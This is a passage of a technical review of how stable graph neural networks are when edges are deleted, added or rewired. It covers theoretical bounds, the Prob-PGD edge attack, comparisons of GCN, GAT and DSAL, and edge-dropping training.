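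Gama and colleagues tested their theory on a film recommender like the one Ruiz and colleagues describe, with 1,582 films and estimated correlations as edge weights. The task was to predict a user's rating of *Star Wars*. They compared an ordinary one-layer network with one whose training penalised steepness, using the integral Lipschitz condition. In one experiment they trained on a graph estimated from 90% of the training data and then ran the network on graphs estimated from less data. The penalised network's outputs moved about a tenth as far as the ordinary network's, and its clean error was just as low (0.83 against 0.84). The theory therefore identified a property that makes a network more stable, but its bounds lay well above the measured changes, as the paper acknowledges, so they would be poor forecasts for a particular test.

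### Bounds that depend on the altered edges' degrees

The value of ε says nothing about which edges changed. Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2020), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring*, replaced it with quantities that a tester can read off the graph. They studied rewiring that preserves every node's degree: delete the edges u–v and u′–v′, then add u–u′ and v–v′. For GCN's matrix S, the change then satisfies

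‖E‖ ≤ max over u of 2R_u / √(d_u s_u)

R_u is the number of rewirings that involve node u, d_u is its degree with the self-loop counted, and s_u is the smallest such degree among the neighbours it loses or gains. The proof bounds the operator norm of a symmetric matrix by its largest row sum of absolute values. Each rewiring changes two entries in node u's row, each of which is at most 1/√(d_u s_u).

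For an L-layer GCN with F features per layer, ReLU, and input features scaled to length 1, the outputs as a whole move by at most

√F · L · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_L‖ · max over u of 2R_u / √(d_u s_u)

The paper's statement of this result puts L under the square root, but its proof gives L itself. Rewiring moves the outputs least when it involves well-connected nodes and is spread across the graph.

Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021), in *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*, extended the approach to ordinary deletions and additions. For deletions alone, their bound is

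‖E‖ ≤ max over u of [ r_u + (k_u − r_u) · α_u / (1 − α_u) ] / √(k_u s_u)

Node u has k_u neighbours and loses r_u of them. s_u is now the smallest number of neighbours that any neighbour of u has, and α_u is the largest fraction of neighbours lost by u or any node next to it. The counts leave out self-loops because this bound is for the normalised matrix without them. The first term in the brackets covers the missing edges, and the second covers the remaining edges, whose coefficients rise when degrees fall. Added edges contribute another term of the same kind.

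Removing the bridge from the six-node graph gives a bound of 0.82, compared with a true norm of 0.38. The bound also assumes that no node is isolated before or after the change. On Cora, random removal at any realistic level breaks that assumption because some papers have only one citation link. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the nodes most likely to be affected.

Multiplying ‖E‖ by a constant that depends on the filter gives a bound on the change in the filter's output. The constant is 1 for a GCN layer, K for a filter S^K, and Σ k|h_k| for a general polynomial when the eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1.

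The 2021 paper tested its reasoning on six kinds of 100-node synthetic graph by changing 10% of the edges and passing noisy signals through a smoothing filter. An attack that searched for damaging changes moved the outputs most. A greedy method that kept the largest row sum small moved them least on graphs with very unequal degrees. On a graph with hubs, the attack altered edges at nodes with few neighbours, while the greedy method altered edges at hubs. Brown's thesis found the same dependence on degree when deleting single edges from Cora.

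### Random errors and preserved communities

Random errors partly cancel, and worst-case bounds ignore this. According to Kenlay and colleagues' 2020 paper, earlier work had shown that a filter on a randomly varying graph behaves on average like a fixed filter. The spread around that average is easy to calculate for a layer that sums its neighbours' features. If each edge disappears with probability p, the expected squared change at node u is

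p² (Σ x_v)² + p(1 − p) Σ x_v²

Suppose each edge is deleted with probability p = 0.1 and node u has four neighbours. If all four have feature +1, the expected squared change in the sum of their features is 0.52. If two have +1 and two have −1, it is 0.36. Zero-mean Gaussian noise of matching strength (variance 0.1 on each edge weight) gives 0.40 in both cases. Deletion has a larger effect when neighbours agree because, on average, it shrinks their sum towards zero. GCN's degree normalisation removes most of that shift.

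Nguyen, He and Wai (2021), in *On the Stability of Low Pass Graph Filter*, asked when a filter can withstand a large number of rewired edges, a case in which bounds proportional to ‖E‖ say little. Their answer uses the Laplacian, plain or normalised, in place of S. The eigenvectors for its smallest eigenvalues separate the graph's communities, as the Fiedler vector separated the two triangles. A low-pass filter keeps these pieces of a signal and suppresses the rest. Suppose that a gap follows the k-th smallest eigenvalue in both the original and the altered graph. Then

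‖H(S) − H(Ŝ)‖ ≤ 2Mη + B‖Λ_k − Λ̂_k‖ + 2M‖V_k − V̂_k‖

M is the largest value of |h| below the gap and B its steepness there. Λ_k and V_k hold the first k eigenvalues and eigenvectors, with hats for the altered graph. The ratio η compares the strongest response above the gap with the weakest response below it. (The paper's definition of η includes the cutoff point in both ranges, so no continuous response can have η below 1 as the definition requires. Evaluating h only at the two graphs' eigenvalues fixes this, and the proof still works.)

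The number of rewired edges doesn't appear in the bound. If the communities survive, the first k eigenvalues and eigenvectors barely change, and a small η keeps the remaining terms small. Nguyen and colleagues apply this to random graphs with equal-sized communities, where rewiring preserves the edge probabilities within and between communities. For the normalised Laplacian, the difference between the two matrices shrinks as 1/√(log n), where n is the number of nodes. This is so slow that going from Cora's 2,708 nodes to a million reduces the difference by only about a quarter. Average degree must also grow with log n, whereas a typical Cora paper has four neighbours. The result explains why heavy rewiring within communities can do little harm, but it offers no guarantee for a citation network of ordinary size.

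### The average movement for given features

The bounds so far assume the worst possible features. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead average over the features that a model is likely to receive. Let E now be the change in the filter itself, H(S) − H(Ŝ), and let K be the second-moment matrix of the features, whose entry K_ij is the average product of the features at nodes i and j. Then

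average of ‖Ex‖² = ⟨K, EᵀE⟩ = Σ_ij K_ij (EᵀE)_ij

This is an equality, which follows from writing ‖Ex‖² as the sum of x_i x_j (EᵀE)_ij over i and j and averaging each product x_i x_j. The matrix E contains the changes to the graph, and K contains the averages of x_i x_j, which measure how the features of different nodes are related.

For the toy graph's fixed features, K = xxᵀ, and its entries are +1 for two nodes in the same triangle and −1 for two nodes in different triangles. The table gives the total squared movement of the six GCN outputs for these features and for others of the same length.

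| Features | Bridge removed | Edge 1–3 removed |
|---|---|---|
| +1 in the left triangle, −1 in the right | 0.365 | 0.058 |
| Independent random signs | 0.155 | 0.220 |
| +1 at every node | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| Worst case for that edge | 0.714 | 1.058 |

With the actual features, removing the bridge moves the outputs six times as much as removing edge 1–3, because the nodes the bridge joins have opposite features. A worst-case analysis and an average over random signs both give the reverse ranking.

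When the features are unknown, every direction is equally likely, and the average squared movement for features of length 1 is ‖E‖_F²/N, where ‖E‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of E. For a filter that sums neighbours, deleting one edge of Cora gives an average of 2/2,708, while the worst case is 1, which is 1,354 times larger. The worst case can therefore greatly overstate the movement for an edge picked without regard to the features.

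Zhang and colleagues also work out how changes to several edges interact. With ±1 features and a filter that sums neighbours, deleting two edges that share no node gives a squared movement of 4. Deleting two edges at the same node gives 6 if the two lost neighbours have the same feature, and 2 if their features are opposite, because the losses at that node cancel. An attacker who deletes a node's similar neighbours and adds dissimilar ones therefore moves that node's output a long way with few changes.

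If a tester already has the features and both graphs, they can run a single layer on each graph and subtract the outputs, so the formula adds nothing. It is useful when the features vary or aren't available yet, and when searching for the edges with the largest effect.

For a network with L layers and F input features, Zhang and colleagues give an upper bound instead of an equality. With a correction, it is

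average of ‖X_L − X̂_L‖² ≤ L · F · c^(2L) · C^(2L−2) · ‖W₁‖² … ‖W_L‖² · [ (L − 1)‖E‖² tr(K) + ⟨K, EᵀE⟩ ]

X_L and X̂_L are the outputs on the two graphs, c is the steepness of the nonlinearity, C is an upper bound on the operator norm of the filter before and after the change, and tr(K) is the sum of K's diagonal entries. Hidden layers must map 0 to 0. For a GCN with ReLU, c and C both equal 1.

The factor L at the front corrects the paper's bound. The paper's proof assumes that the squared size of a sum is at most the sum of the squared sizes, which holds only when the pieces don't reinforce each other. For example, suppose ten nodes all link to one another and five edges that share no nodes are deleted. With A as the filter and two ReLU layers whose parameters and input features are all 1, every output falls from 81 to 64. The total squared movement is 2,890, but the printed bound is only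 1,620. Multiplying by L = 2 raises the bound to 3,240.

The corrected bound is still never worse than the squared version of Kenlay and colleagues' GCN bound, but it can't be much better, because the features' correlations enter only one of its L terms. For two layers, the improvement is at most a factor of two.

### Prob-PGD

Zhang and colleagues turned the formula into an attack, Prob-PGD, which looks for the m changes to the graph that make ⟨K, EᵀE⟩ largest. The attack first lets each pair of nodes change by an amount between 0 and 1. It repeatedly moves these amounts in the direction that increases the objective and scales them back to fit the budget of m changes, then fully changes the m pairs with the largest amounts. It requires the graph, the features and the type of filter, but no labels.

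They compared it with changing random pairs of nodes and with Wst-PGD, a similar search that assumes worst-case features. For Cora, the attacks changed 1,000 pairs after training. The table gives accuracy, with how far the outputs moved in brackets. GIN here is a simplified version of the network that sums neighbours' features. MUTAG is a set of 188 molecules that a model sorts into two classes.

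| Model and data | Intact graph | Random pairs | Wst-PGD | Prob-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 80.1% | 78.3% (93) | 78.5% (97) | 77.9% (106) |
| GIN, Cora | 74.9% | 71.8% (974) | 73.8% (16,901) | 56.7% (43,565) |
| GCN, MUTAG | 70.0% | 73.2% (2.2) | 69.2% (2.0) | 42.9% (3.1) |
| GIN, MUTAG | 82.9% | 70.5% (29) | 76.3% (37) | 76.6% (96) |

Prob-PGD moved the outputs most in every row and lowered accuracy most in three of the four. GIN is far more sensitive than a GCN because it does not divide its sums by the degree. In the multilayer bound, C is 1 for a GCN, but for GIN it grows with the largest degree, which is 168 on Cora.

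The molecule results involve much larger changes than the stated budget suggests. Zhang and colleagues describe the budget as 5% of edges, but their appendix defines it as 5% of n², where n is the number of atoms. For a molecule of 18 atoms, that is 16 changes, nearly as many as the 17 bonds needed to hold it together.

The Cora experiment is also mostly a test of added edges, at least for the random baseline. About one pair of papers in 700 has an edge, so changing 1,000 random pairs deletes only one or two edges. For the GCN, Prob-PGD lowered accuracy by 0.4 points more than random changes did, which is within the variation between trained models. These results don't show how well the formula would find the most harmful deletions, but restricting the search to existing edges would be a simple way to test this.

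### Large movements that do no harm

Zhang and colleagues' results show that a larger movement in the outputs doesn't always mean a larger drop in accuracy. For GIN on Cora, Wst-PGD moved the outputs about 17 times as far as random changes did, though with wide variation between models, but lowered accuracy less. For GCN on MUTAG, random changes moved the outputs and raised accuracy by three points.

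In the toy graph, removing the bridge moves the outputs a lot, but towards the correct classes. Removing edge 1–3 moves them much less, but brings node 3 closer to being misclassified. Ranking the two deletions by output stability would therefore wrongly rate removing the bridge as more harmful.

Outputs can move in the wrong direction without changing any prediction. For example, deleting edges 1–2 and 5–6 and adding 1–5 and 2–6 leaves every degree unchanged, and Kenlay and colleagues' bound gives ‖E‖ ≤ 2/3, which equals the true norm. The outputs of nodes 1 and 2 fall from 0.955 to 0.289, and those of nodes 5 and 6 rise from −0.955 to −0.289. The total squared movement is 1.78, nearly five times that from removing the bridge, but all six predictions are still correct.

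How far a node's outputs must move to change its prediction depends on its margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest class scores. If the margin is g, the predicted class can change only if the node's list of scores moves by at least g/√2. So if every node has a margin of at least g, a total squared movement of T can change at most 2T/g² predictions. In the toy graph, the sign of a single output decides each node's class, and the smallest distance from zero is 0.577, so the limit is T/0.333. Removing edge 1–3 gives a limit of 0.17, which is below one, so no prediction changes. Removing the bridge gives 1.1, which allows one change, although none occurs.

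Unchanged predictions may also be bad ones. In their paper on relative perturbations, Gama, Ribeiro and Bruna add a penalty on |λh′(λ)| to the training loss and point out that, if the penalty is too strong, training pushes every filter coefficient towards zero, which makes the network stable but useless. A report of output stability should therefore include accuracy on the clean graph, as should a report of accuracy on a damaged graph.

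### Why one literature calls GNNs stable and another calls them fragile

Signal-processing papers prove that GNNs are stable, while security papers report that changing a few edges can flip their predictions. These results are compatible because they concern different quantities.

In the theorems, "stable" means that the output change is at most proportional to the size of the change in S. The constant may be huge, and deleting one edge may change S a lot. If two nodes have only each other as neighbours, deleting their edge changes S by a matrix of norm 1, as large as the norm of S itself. If the two nodes have 100 neighbours each, the norm of the change is about 0.01. Both deletions count equally towards an attacker's limit on the number of edges changed. Gama and colleagues state that they study errors in estimating a graph and changes in the graph over time, and they leave crafted attacks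 to other work.

The theorems also add up movement over all nodes, whereas many attacks concentrate on one. In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, Nettack flipped the predictions for about 28% of its chosen targets by changing a single edge for each. Zhang and colleagues changed 1,000 edges in Cora, or about 0.7 edge ends per node, yet the GCN lost only two points of accuracy. The number of changes per scored node is similar, but Nettack selects each edge to push one target across its decision boundary, while Prob-PGD is designed to maximize total movement in any direction, much of which doesn't reduce accuracy.

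Gama and Kenlay's bounds assume the worst possible features but not the worst node, meaning one with few neighbours and a small margin. A tester can check for such nodes by dividing the change in each node's scores by its margin and reporting the largest ratios along with the average. Because the bounds already cover the worst features, the difference between averages and worst cases doesn't fully explain the conflict.

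## Comparing models and testing the blame on fixed aggregation

GCN came last in both of the RW-NSGCN tests. He and colleagues attribute this to fixed adjacency aggregation, which leaves training no way to correct coefficients computed from a damaged graph. That is plausible, but a low score alone can't establish it, because a GCN can also score badly when it is poorly tuned, and the models that beat it usually differ from it in several ways.

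The claim also treats two properties of GCN as one. Training cannot change its coefficients, and those coefficients are computed from the given edges. GAT learns its coefficients but still depends on the given edges. A GCN run on a repaired edge list still has fixed coefficients, but it no longer depends entirely on the original graph.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test would damage the graph in the same way for models that differ only in how they aggregate. Holding GAT's attention vector a at zero allows such a comparison, because every attention score is then 0 and the softmax weights the node and each of its neighbours equally. This frozen GAT has the same layers and the same W as the ordinary one, but its coefficients depend only on the graph. Any difference between the two on the same damaged graphs comes from learning the coefficients.

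Each model also needs its own no-edge control, because a model that barely uses edges loses little when they are removed. The tester should also tune every model with the same effort, because one architecture can score very differently in different experiments. On the intact CiteSeer graph, GraphSAGE scored 34.4% in *Decoupled Structure-Feature Alignment via Alternating Optimization for Graph Learning* and 69.1% in *ADEdgeDrop* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a gap that could hide almost any effect of aggregation.

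The standard GAT and GraphSAGE don't use edge weights, so they are useless as comparisons when noise is added to the weights. Comparing GCN with a GAT that receives the weights as edge features would be fairer.

### How the alternatives should help

| Change to the model | When edges are missing | When edges are false |
|---|---|---|
| Learned attention | can discount misleading neighbours that remain | can discount false neighbours |
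| Node's own features kept apart | own features keep their full strength | own features keep their full strength |
| Reweighting edges by feature similarity | helps little unless it also links non-neighbours | lowers the weight of unlike neighbours |
| Relearning the graph | can restore edges | can remove edges |
| Gating between structure and features | can lean on the node's own features | can lean on the node's own features |
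| Sampling non-neighbours | adds evidence that doesn't need the lost edges | adds evidence besides the false edges |
| Random edge dropping in training | accustoms W to thinned graphs | no direct help |

Attention can help even after a deletion. In the six-node graph, deleting edge 1–3 leaves node 3 with one helpful neighbour, one misleading neighbour and itself. Weighting these equally gives node 3 an output of 1/3, down from 1/2 on the intact graph. A GAT that had learned to give almost no weight to neighbours of the opposite sign would keep the output near 1 in both cases. But attention scores also depend on the node's own features, so a node with misleading features may give too little weight to its helpful neighbours.

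Models that sample non-neighbours, such as RW-NSGCN, push a node's vector away from the vectors of sampled nodes it has no edge to. The sample could include a true neighbour whose edge the test deleted, but this would rarely happen on a graph the size of Cora.

Relearning the graph is the most direct answer to a wrong adjacency matrix. Tenorio, Rey and Marques (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Network based on Graph Denoising*, train the network's parameters Θ and a new graph matrix S together:

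minimise over Θ and S: training loss + α Σ|S_ij − S̄_ij| + λ Σ|S_ij|

S̄ is the observed graph. The α term keeps S close to S̄, and the λ term encourages S to have few edges. The algorithm alternates between training Θ as usual with S fixed and making small updates to S with Θ fixed. The update for S adds weight to a pair with no observed edge only if doing so lowers the training loss by more than α + λ per unit of weight. It starts to weaken an observed edge as soon as doing so lowers the loss by more than α − λ per unit (assuming α is the larger). The method therefore removes false edges more readily than it restores missing ones. It also cannot restore an edge that lies too far from every labelled node to affect the training loss.

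Tenorio and colleagues tested the method on small networks of university web pages, rewiring edges at random and repeating each experiment 50 times. On one of them, Cornell, accuracy stayed constant as the share of rewired edges grew, while the same GNN without relearning became less accurate. This comparison does isolate one change, but Liu and colleagues found that a GCN scored higher on networks of this kind with no edges at all. The λ term rewards discarding edges, so constant accuracy might mean that the model had learned to do without them. An MLP would have shown whether this was so, but Tenorio and colleagues compared only GNNs.

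### Feature similarity helps against false edges, not missing ones

*Node Feature Kernels Increase Graph Convolutional Network Robustness* (Seddik, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the best theoretical argument for blaming fixed aggregation. It analyses a GCN with random parameters and two classes of nodes as the number of nodes grows. If the edges carry no information about the classes, the main pattern in the network's output (its leading eigenvector) has no correlation with the labels, however informative the features are, because the averaging hides the features in noise.

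They confirmed this on a synthetic graph of 1,600 nodes whose edges ignored the classes. A GCN scored 50.5%, which is about chance, and 66.4% after they added a feature kernel, a matrix whose entry for nodes i and j is the inner product of their features. Each node in that graph has about 400 neighbours, so its self-loop has almost no weight. Deleting edges from a citation network has the opposite effect, because a node with fewer neighbours gives more weight to its own features. This failure of fixed aggregation therefore comes from having too many bad edges, and it weakens as edges are removed.

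On real graphs, Seddik and colleagues averaged the usual GCN matrix with a normalised version of the kernel, keeping the kernel's entries only where the damaged graph still had an edge. The table gives accuracy in per cent for one-layer networks.

| Graph | Model | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | GCN | 79.4 | 67.5 | 76.0 |
| Intact | GCN with kernel | 76.9 | 68.1 | 74.7 |
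| Half the edges removed | GCN | 72.5 | 63.5 | 74.0 |
| Half the edges removed | GCN with kernel | 71.2 | 64.8 | 73.3 |
| Edges doubled at random | GCN | 64.1 | 55.4 | 60.6 |
| Edges doubled at random | GCN with kernel | 73.4 | 64.9 | 71.3 |

With half the edges removed, the model without the kernel averages 70.0% over the three datasets and the model with it averages 69.8%. With the edges doubled, the averages are 60.0% and 69.9%. The kernel adds about ten points when there are false edges but does not help when edges are missing, as expected, since it only reweights surviving edges. Seddik and colleagues also tried keeping large similarities between any two nodes, which could have replaced lost edges, but this performed worse.

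Their four-layer experiments on Cora compare more designs, including GCNII, which feeds the input features back into every layer, and a model that combines the outputs of all the layers. With half the edges removed, all six models scored between 72.2% and 75.0%, and the plain GCN came second with 74.2%. With enough false edges added to double the total, scores ranged from 53.5% for the plain GCN to 72.9%. The choice of architecture affected scores far more when false edges were added than when edges were removed.

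*Topology-Aware Gaussian Graph Repair for Robust Graph Neural Networks* reports more encouraging results for deletion. Its two repair methods build extra neighbourhoods from the features and then run an ordinary GCN on the repaired graph. Both outperformed the plain GCN on every dataset as edges were removed. Seddik and colleagues' long-range similarities failed, perhaps because the methods pick the extra links differently. The GCN still aggregates with fixed coefficients on the repaired graph, so its success suggests that the problem is the quality of the edges rather than the fixed coefficients.

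### An early comparison of eight models

In *A Comparative Study on Robust Graph Neural Networks to Structural Noises*, Zhang and Pei (2021) trained and tested eight models on damaged versions of Cora and CiteSeer, with six runs per setting. They deleted, added or swapped edges at the best-connected nodes, within and between communities, or according to nodes' structural roles in the whole graph.

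GraphSAGE scored highest in most settings. Under edge deletion, the best models were GraphSAGE and FastGCN, a GCN variant that samples nodes at random in each layer. Neither learns how much each neighbour should count. If fixed coefficients caused GCN's weakness under deletion, these two models should have been weak too.

GraphSAGE's separate parameters for a node's own features are a likelier reason for its robustness than sampling, although Zhang and Pei discuss it as a sampling method. Sampling probably isn't the cause because, with the sample sizes that Hamilton and colleagues used, 25 and 10, the sample for a typical Cora paper with four neighbours would include nearly all of them. GraphSAGE did poorly when the graph contained isolated nodes, which complicates a deletion test because heavy deletion creates them.

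Pro-GNN, which relearns the graph on the assumption that linked nodes have similar features, stayed near the middle of the ranking, and its accuracy fell smoothly under every kind of noise. GRCN, which predicts missing edges and revises edge weights, did best when many edges had been swapped. The study is now five years old, and its accuracy curves lack a no-edge control. Its ranking is useful mainly for showing that the best model depends on how the graph is damaged.

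### DSAL on CiteSeer

*Decoupled Structure-Feature Alignment* (2026) introduced DSAL, which combines several of these ideas. An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct each node's features without using any edges, and training pulls the middle layer of a GNN towards these compressed features. Each GNN layer sends some of its channels through a GCN and the rest through GraphSAGE. A gate between 0 and 1, computed for each node, sets the strength of the two outputs.

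Every model was trained on the intact graph, and random edges were changed only during testing. The table shows mean accuracy on CiteSeer in per cent and the drop in percentage points.

| Model | Intact | Half removed | Drop | Half added | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 58.9 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 48.4 | 10.5 |
| GAT | 60.8 | 59.5 | 1.3 | 47.4 | 13.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 34.4 | 32.7 | 1.7 | 30.7 | 3.7 |
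| DSAL | 67.8 | 65.0 | 2.8 | 57.3 | 10.5 |

DSAL has the highest accuracy in every column, but it was already ahead on the undamaged graph. It loses the most accuracy when edges are missing and the same amount as GCN when there are false edges. GAT, the only model here that learns a coefficient for each neighbour, loses slightly less than GCN when edges are deleted but more when there are false edges, where attention should have helped most.

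The accuracy drops under edge deletion are too small to rank the models. With half the edges removed, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 14.9 points for GCN, 5.8 for GAT and 3.5 for DSAL. Even averaged over ten runs, GCN's accuracy would have a standard error of nearly five points.

The baselines also look badly trained. On intact CiteSeer, a plain GCN reached 70.7% in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and a single-layer GCN reached 67.5% in Seddik and colleagues', about the same as DSAL's 67.8%. The DSAL experiments used a learning rate of 0.1 for every model, ten times the rate in Chen and colleagues' tests, which may explain why some GCN runs apparently failed.

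An ablation, which removes parts of the model one at a time, gives better evidence about the cause. A GCN with the feature-alignment penalty but no GraphSAGE branch or gate scored 66.1% on CiteSeer and 79.2% on Cora, compared with 67.8% and 79.4% for the full model. So changing only the training gives a model with entirely fixed aggregation most of DSAL's gain on CiteSeer and nearly all of it on Cora. This does not hold on the web-page networks, where linked nodes usually belong to different classes. On Wisconsin, the aligned GCN scored 23.1% and DSAL scored 62.6%.

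The gate's formula casts doubt on the paper's claim that DSAL is stable partly because the gate relies less on structure when the structure is damaged. The gate's only input is the node's current vector, which in the first layer is the node's original features. Deleting edges therefore cannot change the first gate and can change later gates only indirectly. In both branches, the graph also determines how much each neighbour contributes, so DSAL does not learn to rely on one neighbour more than another.

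### Training with random edge dropping

DropEdge is a training method that deletes a new random set of edges at every training step and normally uses the full graph for prediction. It keeps the same aggregation rule and changes only W. It should help in a deletion test because the network was trained on graphs with missing edges.

Lee, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Buffer*, explain why the gain is usually small. Write P for a node's true class probabilities, Q(G) for the model's prediction from the node's full neighbourhood, and Q(G̃) for its prediction from a thinned one. The loss under edge dropping then splits into two parts:

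KL(P ‖ Q(G)) + average under P of [log Q(G) − log Q(G̃)]

The first part uses KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions are from the true labels. The second part measures how much those predictions change when edges are removed. On PubMed, DropEdge reduced the second part but raised the first by about as much, so test accuracy barely changed. Lee and colleagues saw the same tradeoff on every dataset they tried.

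They trace the problem to the aggregation step. In an MLP layer, the difference between two outputs is at most a constant times the difference between the two inputs. For a GCN layer on two versions of a graph, the bound has an extra term,

C₁ · |V| · ‖S₁ − S₂‖

where C₁ depends on the layer's parameters, |V| is the number of nodes, and S₁ and S₂ are the two normalised matrices. Even identical inputs can therefore give different outputs. This looks like support for blaming GCN's aggregation, but any layer that uses edges must be able to respond when they change, whether it learns its coefficients or not. Only a layer that ignores the graph escapes.

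Their remedy is a correction added to each layer's aggregated output:

(D + I)^(−1) · H · W_B

D holds the node degrees, H holds the node's vectors from all the earlier layers, and W_B holds new parameters. Lee and colleagues first train the GNN normally and freeze it, then train only W_B with edge dropping. A node with four neighbours receives the correction at a strength of 1/5, which rises to 1/2 if deletion leaves it one neighbour. The correction grows as neighbours disappear, and it draws on the node's own information. Lee and colleagues report improvements across 12 node-classification datasets. The degrees determine the strength of the correction, so it is a fixed function of the graph, like the aggregation in the model it corrects.

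Chen and colleagues compared training methods on GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE, all with two layers and the same width and learning rate. On intact CiteSeer, DropEdge raised GCN from 70.7% to 71.6%, GAT from 70.3% to 70.8% and GraphSAGE from 69.1% to 69.2%. Their own method, ADEdgeDrop, trains a second network to decide which edges to drop based on how similar the connected nodes' features are, and it reached 72.1% with GCN. To test its choices, they trained new GCNs on CiteSeer with 32% of the edges removed. The GCNs scored 69.0% when ADEdgeDrop chose which edges to remove and 67.7% when they were chosen at random, so ADEdgeDrop avoided 1.3 of the 3 points lost to random removal.

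Edge dropping can also lower performance. *From Multi-Class to Multi-Label* (Andrei, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, studied graphs in which a node can have several labels. Across 10,200 training runs on synthetic graphs and further runs on three real ones, dropping edges lowered the score in almost every case, and by more at higher drop rates. Andrei's explanation is that these networks already underfit because many labels have to share one vector per node, so a method against overfitting only removes information they need. Every score came from the full graph, so the thesis does not show whether edge dropping helps when edges are missing.

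### More flexible models can be less stable

The claim about fixed aggregation assumes that a model with more freedom to adapt will cope better. A theorem by Gao, Prorok and Isufi (2023), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Representational Capacity in Graph Neural Networks*, points the other way. They write a layer's filter as

Σ_k Φ_k S^k x

where x is a node feature and each Φ_k is a matrix of learned weights for the edges. The more freedom a model has in choosing Φ_k, the larger the bound on how far its outputs move when S changes slightly.

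| Freedom in Φ_k | Example | Constant in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Same eigenvectors as S | GCN | 2√n · C |
| Eigenvectors shared among the Φ_k but different from those of S | GAT | 2√n · (1 + nε) · C |
| No restriction | general edge-varying network | 2√n · (1 + 2nε) · C |

Here n is the number of nodes, C limits the steepness of the filter's frequency response, and ε measures how misaligned the eigenvectors of Φ_k and S are. For a graph of Cora's size and ε = 0.01, the bound is 28 times as large for the GAT class as for the GCN class with the same C, and 55 times as large for the unrestricted class. The extra factor arises because a misaligned Φ_k spreads an error in one eigenvector of S over many others.

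A larger upper bound does not prove that the outputs change more, so the comparison also depends on experiments. These covered three tasks, none of them node classification. The unrestricted model was best on the intact graph and worst under large perturbations in two tasks, finding where a signal started in a network and predicting film ratings. The most restricted model was best throughout in the third, identifying the author of a text.

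Gao and colleagues limit their conclusions to small relative changes in the edge weights and exclude the removal of links, so their theorem applies more to weight noise than to edge deletion. The theorem also holds the Φ_k matrices fixed when the weights change, whereas a real GAT recomputes its attention on the damaged graph and could be affected less or more. The theorem still undermines the assumption that learning the coefficients must make a model more robust.

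### Equal drops, different reliance on edges

In an invented example, two models each lose 6 points when a test deletes half the edges after training. Model A is an ordinary GCN, and model B combines a GCN with an MLP that does not use the graph. An ordinary MLP, trained separately, scores 60% on the same nodes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact graph | 80% | 78% |
| Half the edges removed | 74% | 72% |
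| Same model, all edges removed | 56% | 70% |
| Gain from edges, intact graph | 24 points | 8 points |
| Gain from edges, damaged graph | 18 points | 2 points |
| Share of the gain kept | 75% | 25% |

Measured against its own no-edge control, model A keeps three-quarters of what its edges contribute, while model B keeps a quarter. The two models show the same drop because model B's edges contributed less to begin with, not because model B is better at using a damaged graph.

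A keeps 70% of its lead over the separate MLP, and B keeps 67%. This comparison shows only whether each model is still worth using, not how much it relies on edges. B may be the safer model to deploy despite its poor use of edges, since it would still score 70% if the whole graph were missing, while A would score 56%.

Model B resembles the design in *Less is More* (2025), which combines a GCN with an MLP and tests it on Cora under Metattack, an attack that alters the graph before training. The combined model scored below its rivals on the clean graph and above them as the share of altered edges approached 25%. The paper credits the MLP, whose output doesn't depend on the edges. Adding an MLP is a sound way to build a robust classifier, but the result is not evidence that a better aggregation rule would have made the GCN robust. The two explanations are even harder to separate on citation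 networks with many labeled nodes, where the words in each paper are nearly enough to classify it.

The best evidence for learned coefficients under deletion still comes from the artificial graph of Coşkun and colleagues, where GATv2 stayed ahead of an MLP at higher levels of deletion than GCN did. But their task was to classify whole graphs. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* uses a task closer to node classification, and there GAT lost more than GraphSAGE when edges were removed. The case against fixed aggregation is fairly strong for false edges but weak for missing ones, which are what a critical-edge test produces. Even for false edges, GAT's large loss in the DSAL test shows that learning the coefficients isn't a reliable fix. Running an ordinary GAT and a frozen one on the same thinned copies of Cora would take little computing time and would test the claim more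 directly than any of these comparisons.
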